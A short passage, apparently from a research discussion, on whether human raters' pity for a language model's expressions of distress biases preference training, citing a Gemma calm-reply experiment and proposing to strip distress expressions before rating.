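Soligo and colleagues came closer when they trained Gemma to prefer calm replies, but they set the calm reply as the preferred one in every pair, so the result is not evidence about raters who feel sorry for the model.

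A more direct approach would be to remove expressions of distress from answers before raters see them. Raters would then have nothing to pity, but they also couldn't judge whether an apology was appropriate.
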